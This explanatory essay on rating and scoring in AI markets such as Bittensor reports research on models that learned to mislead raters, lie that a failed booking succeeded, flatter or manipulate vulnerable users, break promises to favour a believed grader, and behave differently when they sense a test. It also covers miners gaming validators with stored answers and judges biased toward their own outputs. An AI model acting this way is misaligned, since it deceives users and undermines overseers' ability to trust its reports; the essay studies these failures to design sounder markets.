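One of their models answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They trained two versions of it, one with a reward model that imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other with a reward model that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each task, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with two or three simple tests.

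The researchers then hired 35 freelancers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge answers the model gave before and after training. They had three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when their verdicts were correct.

| Training signal | Change in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
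|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. The trained models invented statistics, cherry-picked quotations, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests raters thought of. Raters worked at least as long as before, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was the cause. The models were small, and three minutes is short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, but many raters on public sites spend less.

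In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more direct method, training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was telling them the booking had succeeded.

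In another scenario, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. Average ratings in a feedback market would not have revealed the problem. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also failed to distinguish this chatbot from the original.

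Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would do the same. They argue that paid annotators are harder to target than users because a model usually has no information about the annotators. But raters on a site like Yupp write their own questions, which may reveal a lot about them.

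### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't say how much the ratings contributed compared with other changes, such as those to the model's memory. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

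Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI could reverse its decision within days. A market that pays providers by a fixed formula would have kept paying the flattering model's provider more until someone changed the formula.

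### Siding with the grader

A model can learn to flatter without any notion of a rater, because training reinforces flattering answers. A model with information about its grader, the process that scores its answers, could also adapt when the scoring rule changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this adaptation in versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of training.

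Two copies of each version were trained on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader came to matter much more as training went on. Before seeing any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after seeing those about the task-rewarding grader. Its behaviour therefore changed because of the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

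Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests with trivial choices, such as between single and double quotation marks. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or leadership. Separately, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 versions had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. But a market on a blockchain usually publishes its scoring rule, so such a model could learn what its grader rewards without invented documents.

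### Providers against the scoring code

Automatic scorers are cheaper than human ones, but providers can study them for as long as they like. Learn Bittensor's *Incentive Mechanism* warns subnet owners that miners will exploit any shortcut that fools validators.

ORO, a subnet that pays for AI shopping agents, had this problem within weeks. Schilbe writes in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, on ORO's website, that the leading agents matched each test question to a stored product number instead of shopping. They gave "Processing." as their reasoning and scored more than 90%. When ORO began searching the submitted code for stored answers, some providers disguised them. Others planted keywords to tilt the results.

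ORO now uses the public problems only to decide which agents qualify for a daily race on hidden problems. The score needed to qualify rises with the previous winner's result. Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents with good qualifying scores also did well on the hidden problems, and that ORO removed agents with stored answers. He gives no figures, and three races are a small sample.

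Schilbe also admits that no secret lasts in an open network, because validators can collude with providers and everyone sees a problem once ORO has used it. ORO therefore has to keep writing new problems. It has since replaced its fixed problem set with successive versions, each frozen while agents compete on it, and it withholds race scores until it can safely reveal them.

ORO also uses an LLM judge as a defence, to read each agent's reasoning. TAO Daily's *How ORO Used Subnet Data to Train a Powerful Shopping Agent* explains that the judge's score is multiplied by the score for finding the right product. Suppose one agent scores 0.65 for its products and 0.8 for its reasoning, which gives it a final score of 0.52. An agent with 0.60 and 0.9 gets 0.54 and wins. Providers who can no longer store answers can therefore still gain by writing more impressive explanations.

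Other subnets are changing their scoring. Ridges, which pays for coding agents, plans to move away from fixed public datasets because they encourage overfitting, according to TAO Daily's *Ridges x Subnet Summer*. On the subnet Score, validators use vision-language models to produce reference answers for judging providers' video analysis. TAO Daily's *Score (SN44) Launches New Incentive Mechanism* calls this far harder to exploit, but a provider that makes the same mistakes as the reference models would presumably score well. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Ecosystem Highlights of the Week* reports only that the subnet Vidaio had resolved its exploits. The validator Crucible Labs expects subnet owners to pause registration until they have fixed an exploit. According to its *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*, a pause stops everyone's income on the subnet, including honest providers'.

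Fixed tests become less useful over time elsewhere too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that models can learn the answers to this public coding benchmark from their training data. OpenAI also audited about a quarter of the benchmark's problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

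Quinque, Brady and Cruz (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*, propose replacing the scoring formula with a guessing game. A provider or a validator answers a question, and other providers guess which of the two wrote the answer. If three of five guess correctly, each of the three earns 0.2 points and whoever wrote the answer gets the remaining 0.4. Validators have more time or better tools, so providers earn more by matching the quality of their answers. But providers also gain by copying the validators' mistakes.

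Quinque and colleagues calculate that colluding providers would earn more than they would otherwise, but less than providers outside the group, so members would want to leave. That argument fails if one person owns all the colluding accounts, because the owner cares about total income, which collusion raises, and so has no reason to leave the group.

### Better answers for the examiner

A provider that can tell validators' test questions from customers' questions can answer the tests honestly with a good model and serve customers with a cheap one. Suppose a good answer costs 1 cent, a poor one costs 0.1 cents, and 20 of every 1,000 questions are tests. Answering only the tests well costs $1.18 per 1,000 questions, compared with $10 for answering every question well.

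The model may make the distinction even if its owner hasn't told it to. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model may realise it is being tested when the question states a preference. In some of the transcripts they reproduce, models reason that they are being tested and choose what they think the evaluator wants.

The most direct remedy is to score a random sample of real customers' conversations after the provider has answered them, so that the provider cannot tell in advance which questions will be scored. But strangers would read these conversations, which would rule the method out for many medical or business questions.

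### Judges that prefer their own kind

An LLM judge that ranks its own answers first may be right, so giving itself higher scores than others doesn't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers, and calls the difference the DBG score. If an LLM gives its own answers 8 points and other models' answers 6, but a trusted judge would give the LLM's answers 7.5, only half a point is self-preference.

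*Play Favorites* (2025) also separated bias from quality, using a statistical model. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour other models from their own families. In *UDA* (2025), which compared judges with each other on the Arena Hard benchmark, the bias ranged from −38% to +90%.

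More recent models still show the effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Even the Qwen model did this, though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%. Most of the bias apparently comes from something in the text itself, whether or not the judges recognise it as their own.

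Judges may still be biased even if a market forbids them from rating models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, whoever made them. If most of a market's validators use the same judge, or its human raters paste in the same chatbot's verdicts, a provider can gain by running that model or imitating its style. The same applies to networks like Fortytwo, where models rank each other, if one model is much more common than the rest.

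Providers can also add text meant to sway the judge. In tests by Robertson and Koyejo, tampering brought LLM judges close to guessing. They add that manipulation can even make a judge rank worse answers above better ones.

### How training amplifies a small bias

A biased score does more damage when developers train the next model on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the ideal result of such training with a formula:

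new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", since the new probabilities must still add up to 1.

Suppose a user mentions a false belief and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects the user, and they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. 100 votes are too few to reliably distinguish this from an even split. The usual reward model converts the preference into a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20β), where β is how strongly training optimises for reward.

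| Strength of training, β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

If a market collects new ratings after each update and developers train on them again, the effect accumulates. Ten rounds with a strength of 1 have the same result as one round with a strength of 10, if raters' preferences stay the same. Raters' bias never exceeds five points, but the model ends up endorsing the false belief in most of its answers.

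The same process can also make a model less sycophantic, for example if raters prefer corrections to agreement 55% of the time. To see which effect is more common, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreement earned the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

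Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, because she may share the misconception behind the question. They haven't tested this. If they are right, sites like Yupp and LM Arena collect ratings in the way most prone to the bias, and having someone else rate the answers would reduce it. But that person might not know what the user needed.

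Another proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. A suitable penalty has been proved to stop training from amplifying such agreement, with the least change to the rest of the model's behaviour. This requires a program that reliably detects the agreement, and training may exploit that program's errors as it exploited the raters' errors.

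At least one Bittensor subnet, ORO, has used its scored attempts to train a shopping agent, according to TAO Daily. It kept the attempts that its filter rated most instructive. ORO reserves separate problems for evaluation and checks that the training data contains no reworded versions of them. This guards against memorisation, but it can't reveal a bias in the judge if the same LLM judge scores both the training and evaluation attempts.

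### Counting and comparing raters

Proof of personhood doesn't help here, because the misled raters are real people. Adding more of them can make the result worse. Wen and colleagues' raters approved 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and 65% afterwards. If 101 raters each approved wrong answers independently at these rates, a majority would approve a given wrong answer about 3% of the time before training and more than 99% of the time after it.

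Stake doesn't help either, and Yuma Consensus penalises the validator who notices the problem. Suppose validators with 90% of the stake are misled by provider A's persuasive answers and score A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. A careful validator with the other 10% scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.7. Under the formulas described earlier, she gets 6.25% of the dividends instead of the 10% she would get by agreeing with the majority. Payment records have the same weakness, since customers who like the answers will pay again.

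Peer prediction rewards raters for sharing a mistake. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and 50 are wrong, but 30 of the wrong ones fool every rater. Raters then call 80 answers "good" and 20 "bad". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays two raters their rate of agreement on a shared task minus their rate of agreement on unrelated ones. Two misled raters always agree on a shared task and match 68% of the time on unrelated ones, so each earns 0.32. A rater who sees through all the wrong answers agrees with a misled peer on only 70 answers and matches 50% of the time on unrelated tasks, so she earns 0.20. If every rater saw through the wrong answers, each would earn 0.50, but no rater gains by being the first to do so.

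Audits against trusted answers can detect the mistake, but penalties based on them would fall on honest raters. In Wen and colleagues' worst case, honest raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A network that confiscated deposits for wrong verdicts would therefore take more from honest raters than from those who guessed.

### Outcomes, experts and assistance

A market could instead judge providers by later outcomes. Quinque and colleagues give the example of Vanta, a Bittensor subnet that pays providers according to how their investment portfolios later perform. They say this works only for forecasts, but a market for shopping agents could check whether customers returned the products, and one for programmers could check whether the code still worked a month later.

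Delayed ratings would have caught the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment as soon as the traveller reached the airport, but not the chatbot that talked users out of going, because those users never learned that the booking tool had failed. Outcomes also depend on luck. If good advice leads to a good result 60% of the time and bad advice 50%, a market needs about 200 results from each provider before the difference amounts to two standard errors. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is easier to carry out, but still relies on users' opinions.

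Expert checks are more reliable where a right answer exists. In Wen and colleagues' study, three to five people with no time limit had agreed on the answers for the passages, and the programs had an average of 34 tests each. A market could use such checks to correct providers' scores instead of fining raters. Suppose the crowd approves 80% of the answers from each of two providers, but experts find that only 50% of the first provider's approved answers are correct, and 90% of the second's. The market could then reduce their scores from 80% to 40% and 72%. Rare, targeted behaviour would be harder to catch. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none with those users.

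Raters could also get help from AI, such as a program that writes more tests or a second model that criticises the answer. Wen and colleagues call for more research on such assistance, but note that few of these methods have been tested on errors as misleading as those in their experiment. In Williams and colleagues' study, AI judges recognised blatant harm but sometimes missed subtler manipulation. An assistant from the same model family as the provider might share its preferences, so it would be better to use one from a different family and test it on answers known to have fooled people.
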